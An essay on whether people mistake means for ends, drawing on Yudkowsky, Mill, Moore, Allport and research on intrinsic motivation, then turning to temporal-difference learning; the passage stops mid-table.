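# Treating means as ends: whether people mistake instrumental goals for terminal ones

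## Means, ends and what it is to confuse them

A terminal goal, or end, is something a person wants for its own sake; philosophers also speak of final ends and intrinsic desires. An instrumental goal, or means, is something a person wants only because of what they expect it to lead to. A man who takes a bus to visit a friend usually has no interest in the bus itself, and if the friend calls to say she is coming to him instead, he stays at home.

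Many writers claim that people often mistake means for ends. They say that people pursue money, jobs or scores as if these were ends in themselves, and cannot say what the money was for when asked. Whether this is true matters for ethics. According to desire-fulfilment theory, a standard account of well-being, a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she desires. If she desires money and has merely forgotten why, getting it might do little for her, and a friend who wanted to help might do better to ignore what she asks for.

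The claim that people confuse means with ends can mean that their wants have changed, that they are wrong about what they want, or that their conduct no longer matches what they want. Evidence for one of these need not be evidence for the others.

### The sister and the penicillin

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) starts *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* from a weakness of English, which uses the verb "want" for both means and ends. A brother can say that he wants to save his sister's life and that he wants to give her penicillin. He wants to give her penicillin because he expects it to cure her pneumonia, and if he expected it to kill her, he would fight just as hard to keep it away from her. His desire for her to live does not depend on any such prediction.

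Yudkowsky then sets English aside and sketches an ideal decision-maker with four parts: a list of actions, a list of outcomes, a utility function that gives each outcome a number for how much the decision-maker wants it, and a function that gives the probability of each outcome under each action. In the example the actions are giving penicillin and withholding it. The outcomes are that the sister lives, with utility 1, and that she dies, with utility 0. The brother believes that she has a 0.9 chance of living with the drug and a 0.3 chance without it. To find the expected utility of an action, he multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability under that action and adds up the results:

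EU(give penicillin) = (0.9 × 1) + (0.1 × 0) = 0.9

EU(withhold penicillin) = (0.3 × 1) + (0.7 × 0) = 0.3

He takes the action with the higher figure and gives her the drug.

Penicillin has no utility of its own in this example. Utility belongs to outcomes, and expected utility belongs to actions. Both are numbers, but Yudkowsky points out that wind speed and temperature are too, and nobody takes them for the same thing. The brother's only reason to want the drug is that giving it has an expected utility 0.6 higher than withholding it. That difference comes entirely from the probabilities, so it can change while the utilities stay at 1 and 0. If he learns that this infection resists penicillin, so that his sister's chance is 0.3 whatever he does, both actions score 0.3 and he has no reason left to want the drug. If, in a variation of Yudkowsky's own, he comes to believe that penicillin causes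 pneumonia and that going without it is the cure, the two probabilities swap. Giving the drug then scores 0.3 and withholding it scores 0.9, so he wants it kept away from her.

With the ends held fixed, instrumental value depends on belief. When a person's beliefs about causes change, her instrumental goals ought to change with them, leaving no desire for means she now thinks are useless. She can also want a useless means without being confused about herself. A brother who gives a drug that does not work, believing that it does, is mistaken about medicine but knows what he wanted the drug for.

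Everyday plans have more steps than this one, and people mostly handle them well. In another of Yudkowsky's examples somebody wants chocolate, which is at the supermarket, which is a drive away, which takes a car, which takes keys, and so the keys go into a pocket. Then the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate in the shop. The whole chain loses its point together, the keys come back out of the pocket, and the planner orders a chocolate pizza. Yudkowsky says that he rarely sees people lose track of plans they devised themselves, and that the muddle tends to set in when they talk about goals in the abstract. (How often it sets in elsewhere is a matter of dispute.)

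In the four-part sketch, actions lead straight to outcomes, so it leaves out intermediate steps such as getting the car keys. These steps appear only once the model includes the chain of causes. They then save the planner work, because once she has found that B generally leads to C, she can aim at B without working out the rest each time. For Yudkowsky, an instrumental value is only this shortcut in calculation, and the planner should drop it wherever B stops leading to C. Getting into the car is normally a good step towards the shop, but not if it means tearing the door off with a steam shovel. The risk is that a planner who no longer works out the rest may keep aiming at B when it no longer leads to C.

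A person can sacrifice an end to prevent something worse, and it is still an end. If saving the sister would somehow cause a black hole to swallow the Earth, the brother would weep and withhold the penicillin. Yudkowsky thinks the common-sense view is right that this doesn't make his wish for her to live conditional on what follows. In the sketch the question doesn't arise, because "she lives and then the Earth goes" is one more outcome with its own utility. A goal is terminal if the person would want it even if it led to nothing further, which is a much weaker condition than wanting it whatever it led to.

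One thing can also be both a means and an end. The University of Hong Kong's ethics teaching page *Intrinsic values* gives the example of freedom, which a person may want because it makes her happier and also want regardless of whether it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) describes a father who wants his child to do well, partly for the child's sake and partly because he would sleep badly otherwise. People who call a desire instrumental normally mean that it is *merely* instrumental, and in that usage the father's desire counts as terminal even though fulfilling it is useful to him. In such cases, it is better to ask how much of the desire would remain if its object stopped being useful than to ask whether the object is a means or an end.

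### One complaint, three conditions

Nate Soares, another writer on AI and rationality, puts the complaint about as bluntly as anyone. In Soares's *Dark Arts of Rationality* there are people who act as if "Acquire Money" were a terminal goal and never notice that money is almost entirely a means. Ask them what they would do if money were no issue and they had plenty of time, and they stare blankly. The other case is "Have a Job". Soares found it in a wiki entry, the Alignment Forum's *Terminal Value*, which describes a student who studies purely to gain a professional qualification: getting a job is his terminal value, and good grades are the means to it. Soares objects that a job is plainly a means as well, and adds that people who treat it as an end often seem aimless once they have found one. (The entry's editors do note that people sometimes call a goal terminal only relative to the lesser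 goals that serve it. Perhaps the student's job is terminal in that sense and no other.)

The essay now opens with a note in which its author disclaims it and says that readers can get the benefits it describes without deceiving themselves. The note affects the essay's advice more than its examples, which are recognisable enough. But the examples leave unclear what is wrong with the people in them.

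A blank stare in response to the question could have several explanations. The woman may have come to want money for itself, and so have no other goal to name, since the question supposes that she already has all the money she could want. She may want money for the sake of things she has never put into words. She may once have had a plan for the money, lost interest in it, and kept earning out of habit. Or she may have been too busy to think about it and could give a good answer in a few days.

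The woman who first wanted money as a means and now wants it for its own sake has an *acquired end*. The woman with the unspoken reasons has a *mistaken end* if she thinks she wants money for its own sake when she wants it only for what it brings. The woman who keeps earning after losing interest in her plan is engaged in *persisting pursuit*, because she still pursues a means although she no longer wants what it was meant to bring and does not want the means itself.

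The aimless jobholder is no easier to classify, because his aimlessness fits two explanations. He may have wanted a job as an end and, having got one, have nothing left to aim at. Or he may have wanted it for respect or companionship, mistaken the job itself for the goal, and now have the job without the companionship.

Soares uses "terminal goal" more loosely than Yudkowsky does, for activities that *feel* like ends in themselves, which people do in their free time because they are fun and without needing a justification. In this looser sense, people can hardly be mistaken about their ends, because whatever feels like an end is one. The looser sense also fits the money case badly, since plenty of people who cannot stop earning get no fun out of it. Soares anticipates the objection that money and jobs are not "really" these people's terminal goals, and replies that many people have very little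 idea what their own goals are. The reply is fair, but it assumes that people can be wrong about their ends, which requires the stricter sense of the term.

A person can acquire a new end without confusing means and ends. Soares imagines a young woman who wants the fame, money and lifestyle of a rock star and decides that she must make good music to get them. As long as the music is only a means, she forces herself to practice, cuts corners and writes trite songs. If she came to want good music for its own sake, she would play in every spare hour and write better songs, which would make her more likely to become a star if success depended on merit. She therefore has good reason to acquire the new end, and she can do so knowingly.

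### The saver and the removal test

The three conditions are easier to compare within one person's life. A woman starts saving at thirty-five so that she can travel when she retires. On the first of each month, she moves part of her salary into a savings account. She retires at sixty-five with more than enough for the trips she had planned, but she doesn't go. She spends nothing from the account and now moves part of her pension into it on the first of each month.

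A neighbour might say that the saver has mistaken the means for the end. To check whether and in what sense she has, we can apply a *removal test*, in which we ask whether she would still want or pursue the thing if it no longer led to anything else. The University of Hong Kong's page uses the same idea to argue that money lacks intrinsic value, since it has no value once it stops being a means of getting something else. But that argument is about what money is worth, while the removal test concerns what the saver wants, and these can differ. One of the page's exercises is to look for something that one desires as an end in itself without thinking it valuable in itself, and her savings balance could be an example. Soares observes that money is almost entirely instrumental in nature, but it doesn't follow that nobody wants it for its own sake.

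To apply the test, suppose a court permanently blocks withdrawals from her account. She can still deposit money, and the balance on her statement still rises, but no one, including her and her heirs, will ever withdraw any of it.

If the balance has become an acquired end, then at some point in those thirty years she came to care about watching it rise, and she still wants it to grow. She may pay in less than before, because the balance no longer has a use and the pension money does, but a higher figure still pleases her and a lower one would bother her.

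Suppose instead that the balance is a mistaken end. Before the court's order she would have said, sincerely, that building up her savings was what mattered to her, and because she believed this she counted every possible trip as a loss. But she had wanted the money for travel all along. Once she understands what the freeze means, she finds, perhaps to her own surprise, that she doesn't care about the balance, and she stops paying in. She is upset that she will never see Lisbon.

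In the case of persisting pursuit, she stopped wanting to travel some years ago, say after the death of the friend who was to go with her. She has no particular feeling about the balance. She makes the transfer on the first of the month because it is the first of the month, and she may well continue after the freeze, at least for a while.

The comparison should also include a saver with none of these conditions, for whom the money was only a means and nothing had gone wrong.

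| | Does she want the balance once it leads to nothing? | What does she do? | Her own account of her goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary means | No | Stops saving | Right: she was saving in order to travel |
| Acquired end | Yes, for its own sake | Goes on saving, perhaps less | Can be right: she likes to see the balance grow |
| Mistaken end | No, once the loss sinks in | Stops saving, perhaps to her surprise | Wrong: she said she wanted the balance for itself |
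| Persisting pursuit | No, and she had already stopped wanting the travel | Goes on saving for a time | Can be right: she no longer wants anything from the money |

Only the mistaken end requires a false belief about what one wants. The saver with an acquired end may be worse off for having acquired it, and her younger self might be appalled, but she can still be right about what she wants. So can the saver in persisting pursuit, who could truthfully say that she has no use for the money and does not much care about it. Her failing, if it is one, is that her conduct does not match her wants.

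False beliefs about oneself can also accompany the other two conditions. A woman who has come to love the balance may keep telling her sister that she is saving for the big trip. She then mistakes an end for a means, which is the reverse of the usual charge. A woman who saves from routine may invent a reason when pressed. Either could correct her false belief and remain in the same condition, since the first would still want the balance and the second would still make transfers. With a mistaken end, the false belief is itself the condition, so correcting the belief removes the condition.

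The difference matters to anyone who wants to help her. Telling her that money is only a means might prompt the saver with a mistaken end to book a trip right away. The saver in persisting pursuit already knows this but doesn't act on it. The saver with an acquired end can agree that money is a means for other people and was one for her younger self, but question whether that is relevant to her now.

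### Where the test gives out

The frozen account makes the test look cleaner than it is. One difficulty is that money serves a great many ends at once, so that taking away one of them says little. The University of Hong Kong's page has an exercise with the right structure. John wants to visit Mary because he hopes to borrow her car for the weekend. The car, unknown to him, is in the garage for repairs. Yet if he knew that, he would still want to visit, because he also wants to play with her dog. An observer who saw the car drop out of the picture and the wish to visit survive might conclude that John enjoys Mary's company for its own sake. The observer would be wrong, since it is the dog's company that he wants for its own sake. (The dog died last week, and John does not know that either.)

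The saver's money has more uses than Mary's house. If the saver can't travel, she may still want the money in case of illness or a leaking roof, to leave to her grandchildren, or so that she never has to ask her son for anything. So if she still wants to save after she stops wanting to travel, that is weak evidence of an acquired end. This is why the imagined court had to shut everybody out of the account for ever instead of just grounding the aeroplanes. Even then, a large balance might impress her brother. Removing each further use makes the balance less like money and the question harder for her to answer.

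An attachment to saving can survive the removal of every consequence without making the balance an end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes means from what it calls realizer desires, using the example of a man who holds back from yelling at a drunk in the street because he wants to be civil. Holding back is an instance of being civil, not something that leads to civility later. In the same way, the saver may want above all to be a thrifty person, and paying into the account is an instance of thrift. She would keep paying into the frozen account and look like someone who wants a large balance, even though her end is thrift.

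A cynic could say that the saver only ever wants the pleasant feeling her balance gives her, so money is always a means. Yudkowsky considers a philosopher who similarly claims that a mother helps her son only for the happiness of believing he is well. A mother who dies pushing her son out of the path of a truck is a problem for that claim. Yudkowsky's more general answer is that a person has to *imagine* an outcome in order to aim at it, but the outcome itself need not be something in her mind. A milder test for the saver is whether a forged statement showing a larger balance would suit her just as well as the real one. If it would, the cynic has a case, but if the forgery would make her indignant, she wants the balance itself and not only the feeling.

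Another difficulty is that the removal test nearly always takes place in imagination. Nobody actually freezes the saver's account, so the only result is her answer, and she may not fully believe in the removal she has agreed to imagine. Gloor (2015), in *Means and Ends*, recommends thought experiments for this purpose because they isolate one variable. To find out whether biodiversity matters in itself, for instance, one considers a rare species of rodent on which nothing else depends. Gloor also suggests that people can mistake a means for an end when the two reliably go together in ordinary circumstances. For thirty years a growing balance has meant safety and open possibilities to the saver, so when she tries to picture a balance that means neither, she may still feel the old warmth. If she then reports that she would still want it, her answer may come from the same confusion the test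 was meant to detect.

Her imagination can also mislead her the other way. If she is asked to suppose that money buys nothing, she may picture empty shops and riots and say that she would want no part of it, although she is very attached to her balance. As in the black hole example, the scenario has introduced something dreadful besides the thing being tested. Yudkowsky thinks that questions of the form "Would you do X if Y?" can often reveal where our values come from, but warns that misleading dilemmas make the project error-prone. He adds that people probably do not store the full history of how they came to value what they do. The Alignment Forum entry says that humans cannot fully introspect their terminal values, and leaves open whether they have terminal values clearly distinct from instrumental ones.

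Watching the saver's behaviour instead of relying on her testimony helps identify a mistaken end, since a real removal that she understood would stop the payments. But it doesn't distinguish an acquired end from a persisting pursuit. In both cases she puts money into the account on the first of the month, before the freeze and for some time after it. A similar problem arises in the philosophy of desire. On the simplest theory that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, to desire something is to be disposed to act so as to bring it about. Critics reply that a woman who tends to stutter would then count as desiring to stutter. The saver might likewise be disposed to make transfers without wanting what comes of them.

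A more careful version of the theory helps somewhat. It says that to desire something is to be disposed to take *whatever* actions one believes likely to bring it about. A woman who wants a large balance should therefore be flexible, moving her savings to a bank that pays better interest and looking for a way round any obstacle to the monthly payment. A woman who saves only from routine will make the same transfer to the same account, and if the bank's website is down on the first of the month, she may skip the payment and forget about it. Feelings and attention are also evidence, since people generally take pleasure in what they desire and notice news that bears on it. These signs aren't decisive, because someone who loves her balance may be too lazy to change banks, and someone who saves from routine may feel a small satisfaction at having done the usual thing. But they at least bear on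 whether a saver wants the money, which is how the two women differ.

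## Means that become ends

The saver who now loves her balance originally wanted the money only for her trips. Philosophers and psychologists have often described this change, and they disagree more about what it is than about whether it happens.

### Mill on money and virtue

The philosopher John Stuart Mill, in *Utilitarianism* (1863), used the change from means to end to argue that happiness, by which he meant pleasure and the absence of pain, is the only thing desirable as an end. He thought the only possible evidence that a thing is desirable is that people desire it. Each person desires his own happiness, so happiness is at least one end. To show that it is the only one, Mill had to show that people never desire anything else, but they plainly seem to. Some people want to be virtuous whether or not it benefits them, and opponents of utilitarianism concluded that there are ends besides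 happiness.

Mill agrees that people love virtue for itself, and even says they ought to, including when it brings none of its usual benefits. But he thinks he can explain how this love arises without giving up his conclusion that only happiness is desirable as an end, and he uses money as an example.

Money starts out no more desirable than a pile of shiny pebbles. People want it for what it buys. Since it helps with nearly every wish, they come to associate it with getting what they want, and this association makes them want the money itself. Mill's evidence is that the desire to have money is often stronger than the desire to use it, and can keep growing as the desires that money might serve fade. He says a person in this state has come to want money as a *part* of his happiness rather than a means to it, because having it makes him happy (or he thinks it would) and failing to get it makes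 him miserable.

Mill says much the same of power and fame, but notes that these seem to carry some immediate pleasure of their own, which money does not. This makes money the better example of a means becoming an end. A man who runs for office to get a road built, and finds that he likes giving orders, may only have discovered something he would have liked all along. A bank balance has much less to enjoy in itself, so if someone loves his, the love probably came from what the money could do for him.

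Mill thinks virtue becomes an end in the same way. A child might tell the truth at first only to avoid punishment. Over the years she comes to associate honesty with pleasure and dishonesty with pain, until she wants to be honest for its own sake. But people who love money, power or fame often harm others, whereas people who love virtue benefit them. So a utilitarian should tolerate the love of money until it does more harm than good, and encourage the love of virtue as much as possible. Mill is glad that people can acquire new ends, because he thinks life would be poor if they could take pleasure only in the few things they wanted to begin with.

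He concludes that whatever people desire, they desire either as a means to happiness or as a part of it.

### Are the coins part of the pleasure?

In the "Hedonism" chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore thought Mill cheated by moving from "means" to "part". If happiness is pleasure and the absence of pain, money can be part of happiness only if it is part of one or the other. Moore asks whether Mill believes that the coins themselves are in a person's mind, as part of their pleasant feelings, and argues that if they were, nothing could be distinguished from anything else.

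Moore backs his mockery with an argument that Mill contradicts himself. Mill holds that money is desirable only as a means, but he also admits that people desire it for itself, and by his own rule whatever people desire for itself is desirable as an end. Moore says Mill tries to escape the contradiction by pretending that a mere means to an end is the same as a part of that end, which destroys the distinction between means and ends that his whole doctrine depends on. Moore traces the problem to the word "end", which Mill uses both for what people do desire and for what is worth desiring.

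More charitably, Henry Sidgwick thought in *The Methods of Ethics* that Mill had phrased the point loosely, as one might in a book for a general audience. Money can't be a part of happiness on Mill's definition, but in the same passage Mill also writes of "sources" of happiness and of pleasure, and Sidgwick took this to be what he meant. On this reading, Mill is contrasting someone who values money only for what it buys with a miser, who gets pleasure from the mere thought of having it.

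Sidgwick's correction makes Mill consistent, but it is less clear that the miser still has a new end. If he wants money for the pleasure of thinking about it, money is still a means, though now to a pleasant feeling rather than to bread and coal. If a forged bank statement would make him indignant, as it might the saver, he wants something other than pleasure, and Mill's conclusion is false. Mill can reply that the pleasure is not a further goal that the money serves, because he holds that desiring a thing and finding the idea of it pleasant are one fact under two names. But if that is all he means by pleasure, the claim that people desire only what pleases them excludes very little, because anything a person desired would count as pleasing.

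None of this refutes the psychological claim that a person can come to want for itself a thing she first wanted only for its uses. That can happen whether or not pleasure is the only good. Moore did not deny that misers exist, and Sidgwick described one. Moore's distinction is still useful, because a miser's wanting money for its own sake doesn't settle whether money is worth wanting that way. Mill's only evidence was his observation of himself and other people, which he thought was enough.

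Mill also described acting from habit, which later writers often failed to distinguish from the miser's love of money. He expected critics to object that a man of settled virtue acts without any thought of pleasure, and carries on even when the pleasure has mostly gone. Mill accepted that this happens and attributed it to habit: "we may will from habit what we no longer desire for itself". This process is separate from association, which gives a person a new desire, as when a saver comes to love her balance. Habit keeps a person acting after a desire has gone, as when a saver makes a transfer because it is the first of the month.

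### Allport's independent motives

In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (1937), the American psychologist Gordon Allport objected to the leading theories of motivation, which traced every adult interest to a few drives that all humans share. He thought such theories could not explain why people want such different things. William McDougall, who explained behaviour by inborn instincts, held that a keen collector of bric-a-brac, a kindly old philanthropist and a mother of several children all drew their energy from the parental instinct. Psychoanalysts traced a vast number of interests to sex.

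He accepted that adult motives grow out of earlier ones, and perhaps in the end out of an infant's bodily needs. But he denied that they still depend on those needs. A tree grew from a seed, but the seed no longer feeds it. Likewise, Allport argued, only history connects an adult's interest with the need it came from, and the interest now supplies its own force. He called this *functional autonomy*. (Robert Woodworth had already proposed in 1918 that a "mechanism", meaning a course of behaviour that serves some drive, could become a drive itself.)

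Allport's examples come mostly from ordinary life. A man who went to sea to earn a living later becomes a wealthy banker and still longs for the sea. A musician who first practised hard because somebody sneered at his playing now loves his instrument more than anything, though nobody sneers any more. A good workman can't bring himself to do a slipshod job, even where careful work costs him money. In the most detailed example, a young mother does not want her child and looks after him because she fears the neighbours and the law, or hopes he will support her in old age. She comes to love him through caring for him, and she sticks by him even when he grows up to be a criminal and a drain on her money, and the neighbours blame her for indulging him.

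In these stories, the removal test that the saver had to imagine actually happens. The banker no longer needs the sea for his living, and the mother's original reasons have disappeared or now count against the child. Both remain attached, so it is natural to say that each has acquired an end.

It is less clear that the means *turned into* the end by association, as Mill thought money did. The sailor may have found, while earning his wages, that he liked the sea. Allport also mentions students who take a subject because the class meets at a convenient hour and end up absorbed in it for life. Presumably the convenient hour introduced them to a subject they turned out to like, and they didn't come to like it by associating it with the convenience. They still acquired an end, since they first wanted the class as a means and now want the subject for itself. But people can acquire an end this way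 only if the thing has some appeal of its own, whereas association could attach them to anything that was useful for long enough, however dull.

### Rats, molluscs and piece rates

Allport supported his case with nine kinds of evidence, several of them from animals. Rats that had learned a habit while hungry often kept performing it when they were full. Rats that had learned a long, difficult path to a goal kept using it for a time after learning a short one. W. C. Olson made rats scratch and clean themselves by putting collodion, a solution that dries to a film, on their ears, and he applied it again four days later. A month after the experiment began, he could find no irritation under a microscope, but the rats were still making a great many cleaning movements. Molluscs that burrow in the sand with the tides kept the same rhythm for several days in a laboratory without tides.

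Most of this evidence does little to show that means become ends. The rats on the long path may have wanted the same thing as before and taken a bad route to it. Olson's rats and the molluscs kept doing something after its cause had gone, as we would expect from persisting pursuit, but there is no sign that they had come to want anything new. The well-fed rats may or may not be a case of a means becoming an end.

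The human evidence is more relevant but also has gaps. Allport cites experiments in which people returned to an interrupted task, even against considerable opposition, although nothing deeper seemed to depend on it. So people can want to finish a task for its own sake, but that desire ends when the task does. He also cites studies in which people tended to be interested in what they were good at, and takes these to show that skill turns into interest. But people may equally have practised what already interested them. In factories, workers who had sped up for a special incentive kept the faster pace after the incentive ended. Allport himself calls this a habit, and workers can keep up a habit of working fast without valuing speed for its own sake.

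McDougall raised an objection that exposes the same weakness. If mechanisms can become drives, well-practised habits should be the strongest drives of all, yet adults don't feel an urge to dress or walk just because they are good at it. Allport partly conceded the point, saying that a skill drives people only while they are still learning it. Someone learning to drive a car is eager to practise, but once she can drive, she uses the car to get to places. He argued that lasting interests such as science, art and religion keep their force because nobody ever finishes with them. That answer fits the musician, and even the saver, whose balance could always be larger. But it doesn't fit the factory workers and the scratching rats well, because their behaviour looks like the kind of automatic habit that, on Allport's account, has no force of its own.

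### The motive underneath

A follower of Freud could accept all of Allport's stories but reject his conclusion, arguing that the original motive is still there but hidden. On this view, the miser sincerely believes that he loves money, but he still hoards it because of an old fear or a buried sexual wish. Money would then be a mistaken end rather than an acquired one, because he would want it only to serve the hidden need.

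Allport's best argument against this comes from failed cures. If a buried cause were still producing a phobia, uncovering it should weaken the phobia, but he thought it seldom did. The writer W. E. Leonard could explain why he had once had good reason to fear a locomotive, but not why he was still afraid for no particular reason. This is some evidence for Allport's view, though an analyst can always answer that the patient hasn't yet found the underlying cause. The analyst can likewise say that the banker perhaps still fears poverty unconsciously, and it is hard to see how the banker could prove otherwise.

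In 1940 Allport argued that it was more reasonable to take a motive at face value unless someone could show that an instinct or an infantile fixation lay behind it, which he said people rarely managed to do. That may be a sensible way to assign the burden of proof, but it isn't evidence for his theory. In his last full statement of the theory, *Pattern and Growth in Personality* (1961), he conceded that one cannot always tell whether a motive rests on drives, a childhood fixation or adult commitments, and that motives can be independent of their origins to different degrees.

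Allport wrote the 1940 article to answer the philosopher Peter Bertocci, who had asked why some old mechanisms become self-sufficient drives and others don't, and what keeps a trait constant over time. Bertocci had found a real gap, because if each motive sustains itself, it is unclear why some last for decades or why they form one personality. Allport replied that motives are independent of their origins but never of the self, since a motive always serves the whole person. Five years later, Bertocci objected that this self was both what develops and what does the developing.

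Allport eventually divided functional autonomy into two kinds. A textbook outline from McGraw Hill describes *perseverative* autonomy as the tendency of certain basic behaviours, such as addictive ones, to continue without reinforcement. Allport put the rats and the pull of familiar routine in this category. *Propriate* autonomy, which he thought more important, covers the interests and values that a person feels are most her own and that influence what she notices and remembers. He also named motives that were not autonomous, including some neuroses, although in 1937 he had counted neuroses among his evidence.

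Allport's division resembles Mill's distinction between habit and desire. Persisting pursuit is mostly perseverative, and the acquired ends that interest philosophers are propriate. Addiction fits less neatly, since an addict usually craves the drug and doesn't just keep taking it from routine. Allport never had an account of how a motive becomes independent. He said that it happens because humans are purposive by nature, and that a full explanation would require a better understanding of the nervous system.

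### When an activity feels like its own goal

More recent psychologists have tried to state the conditions under which the change happens. Kruglanski, Fishbach and colleagues (2018), in *A structural model of intrinsic motivation*, start from the usual definition of intrinsic motivation, which is doing something as an end in itself. They propose that people have it when they perceive an activity and its goal as a single thing, and they call this *means-ends fusion*. It comes in degrees. In a later review, Fishbach and Woolley, in *The structure of intrinsic motivation*, give the example of a walk through a park. On the way to work it is a means, and the walker watches her pace so as to arrive on time without getting sweaty. On a free afternoon she walks in order to walk, and if someone asks her why, she has no good answer. (This adds another possible reason for the blank stare that Soares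 got from people who were asked what their money was for.)

Kruglanski and colleagues name four things that make an activity and its goal feel like one. The first is repeated pairing, which is close to Mill's association. Fishbach and Woolley cite pigeons that peck for food and become visibly excited while pecking. The second is a unique connection, in which the activity serves only one goal and no other activity serves that goal as well. Adding purposes can weaken this connection, as when three-to-five-year-olds ate less of a food after hearing that it would help them to read or count. The third is similarity between the activity and its goal, so a training course fuses more easily with self-improvement than with relaxation. The fourth is timing, as the two fuse more strongly when the goal follows the activity sooner.

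Woolley and Fishbach (2018), in *It's about time*, tested whether people are more intrinsically motivated when a reward comes sooner. In one study, they asked people to think about the benefits of a late-night news show, either ones they would get while watching, such as learning something new, or ones they would get afterwards, such as having something to talk about. Those who thought about the immediate benefits were more intrinsically motivated to watch. In another study, people read a book excerpt for a bonus that they expected either immediately or in a month. Those who expected it immediately enjoyed the excerpt more, found it more interesting, and were more inclined to keep reading in their free time. A further study added a group with no bonus, and people with an immediate bonus were more intrinsically motivated than that group too.

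This is a little surprising on an everyday view of rewards, because the readers with the immediate bonus had, if anything, a more vivid reason to treat reading as a mere means, yet they came to like it more. The choice to go on reading also works as a small removal test, because the extra reading was done in free time and wasn't part of the paid task. Both groups were in the middle of the same excerpt, so a wish to finish the story, as in the experiments on interrupted tasks that Allport cited, can't by itself explain the difference between them. A more serious limitation is that some extra interest in a book excerpt is much weaker than a miser's attachment to money, and these studies didn't test whether it would last for thirty years.

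A large body of evidence also points the other way. In a 1973 experiment, Mark Lepper and colleagues promised children who already liked drawing a "Good Player Award" with a gold star and a ribbon. Later, when the children expected no further award, they drew much less than before. Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, describes a review of 101 studies in which people paid for an activity did less of it once the pay stopped than people who had never been paid. Praise did not have this effect, and the results varied a good deal. Still, if pairing an activity with a reward were enough to make it an end, the people who had been paid should have done more of it.

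Fishbach and Woolley answer that it depends on how the reward changes the meaning of the activity. The children were drawing to express themselves, and the award gave them a second purpose that weakened the link between drawing and self-expression. Paid workers expect to be paid, so a bonus doesn't change what their work is for, and an immediate one can make the work more exciting. This explanation is plausible and fits both sets of results, but it makes the theory harder to test unless researchers can predict whether a given reward will fuse with an activity or weaken the activity's link to its original purpose. At the least, Mill's account needs a qualification. Long association with something good may turn a means into an end, but the good thing can also become the reason for an activity that people used to enjoy without it.

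Experiments on mental effort come closest to a real removal test. *The pleasure of effort* (2025) traces the idea to older studies in which rats and children worked harder on a task after being rewarded for a difficult task rather than an easy one. *Rewarding cognitive effort increases the intrinsic value of mental labor* describes a similar experiment with adults. Participants did a working-memory task in which the reward depended on their effort, then chose how demanding their maths problems would be, knowing they would get no more rewards. The researchers predicted that people whose effort had been rewarded would choose harder problems, and the paper's title states the result. *The pleasure of effort* summarises such findings as showing that people can learn to value effort and seek it out even when it brings no immediate external benefit.

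Knowing that the rewards have stopped is a better test than imagining it. But the participants might have chosen harder problems because the rewarded task had left them with a pleasant association with effort, which might have faded after a week of unrewarded maths. Whether that would count as wanting effort for its own sake, or only as being slow to unlearn that it was useful, depends on how people learn to value the steps that lead to a reward.

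### Is an acquired end a mistake?

A person with an acquired end need not be wrong about what she wants, even if the desire began for a poor reason. The saver loves her balance only because it once stood for trips to Lisbon, which can seem like a poor reason to love a number. But the mother in Allport's example loves her son only because fear of the neighbours once made her look after him, and nobody would tell her that her love is a mistake. Most adult attachments would count as mistakes if they needed a respectable origin.

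The saver would commit a fallacy if she reasoned from "money has always been useful" to "money is good in itself". But if Mill is right, she acquired the desire through association rather than reasoning, so there is no bad argument to correct. She may also believe that a large balance is worth having apart from its uses, and Moore would be right to say that her wanting it doesn't make this true. But she could want the balance without believing this, and regard her fondness for it as a harmless taste that other people have no reason to share, as a stamp collector might regard his fondness for stamps.

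The argument that a person has made a mistake is stronger when the new end harms his other ends. Allport describes a businessman who has long been financially secure and who ruins his health, and sometimes his fortune, to carry on his plans. If he cares more about his health than about the plans, he is failing by his own standards. His mistake is then in how he weighs his ends, and he could have made it with an end he had held from the start. If he really does care most about the plans, it is hard to find any confusion in him, even if the outcome is sad.

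Allport's most troubling example is a prisoner who comes to love his shackles. It bothers us because captivity gave him the desire, and satisfying it might not make him better off. He isn't wrong about what he wants, and he may not be weighing his ends badly either. Whether satisfying the desire benefits him is a question about well-being, and he might be unable to answer it even if he knew exactly which of his desires are for means and which are for ends.

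## Worth stored in the steps: learning and habit

Theories of learning explain how people could keep choosing hard maths problems after effort is no longer rewarded, without wanting the effort for its own sake. A learner can attach value to a step that brings no reward itself, such as picking up a car key, and that value can last for a while after the reward it led to has gone.

### A key worth 8.1

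Suppose a woman often drives to a shop for chocolate. The trip takes her through three situations: she has the key in her hand, she sits in the car, and she stands in the shop. Eating the chocolate is worth 10 to her, and nothing before it brings any reward. In temporal-difference learning, a standard method in the mathematical study of learning from reward, she keeps a stored value for each situation and corrects it whenever she moves on to the next:

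V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s is the situation she is leaving and s′ is the one she enters. V(s) is the stored value of s, her current estimate of the reward still to come from there, and V(s′) is the stored value of s′. The reward she gets during the move is r. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes a reward count for less the further off it is. The learning rate α, also between 0 and 1, sets how far she corrects her estimate each time. The arrow means that the right-hand side replaces the old V(s). The part in square brackets is the prediction error, the difference between what she now has reason to expect, r + γV(s′), and what she expected before, V(s).

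Let γ be 0.9 and α be 0.5, and let all three values start at zero. On the first trip, nothing surprises her until she eats the chocolate. Then r is 10 and, because the trip is over, V(s′) counts as 0, so the shop's value rises to 0.5 × 10 = 5. On the second trip, the shop already has value when she reaches it from the car, so the car's value rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 5 = 2.25. The key first gains value on the third trip. After many trips, the values settle at 10 for the shop, 0.9 × 10 = 9 for the car and 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 for the key, and there are no more prediction errors.

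A planner calculates the same figures from what she remembers about how the world works (the key starts the car, the car gets her to the shop, the shop has chocolate). Whenever she needs to know what a situation is worth, she multiplies 10 by 0.9 once for each step. As long as the chocolate stays good, nobody could tell the two women apart by watching them.

Suppose that both fall ill from bad chocolate at a friend's house and can no longer stand chocolate. The planner replaces the 10 with 0, and the values of the key, the car and the shop drop to 0 at once, as they did for Yudkowsky's shopper after the earthquake. The learner's stored values stay the same, because the rule changes a situation's value only when she passes through it, and she was nowhere near her car when she fell ill. The key is still worth 8.1 to her, so she sets off. She gets no prediction error on the way from the key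 to the car or from the car to the shop, since both still have their old values. When she faces the chocolate, she gets a prediction error of −10, and the shop's value falls to 5. The next trips go as follows.

| Stored value | Key | Car | Shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first wasted trip | 8.1 | 9 | 10 |
| After trip 1 | 8.1 | 9 | 5 |
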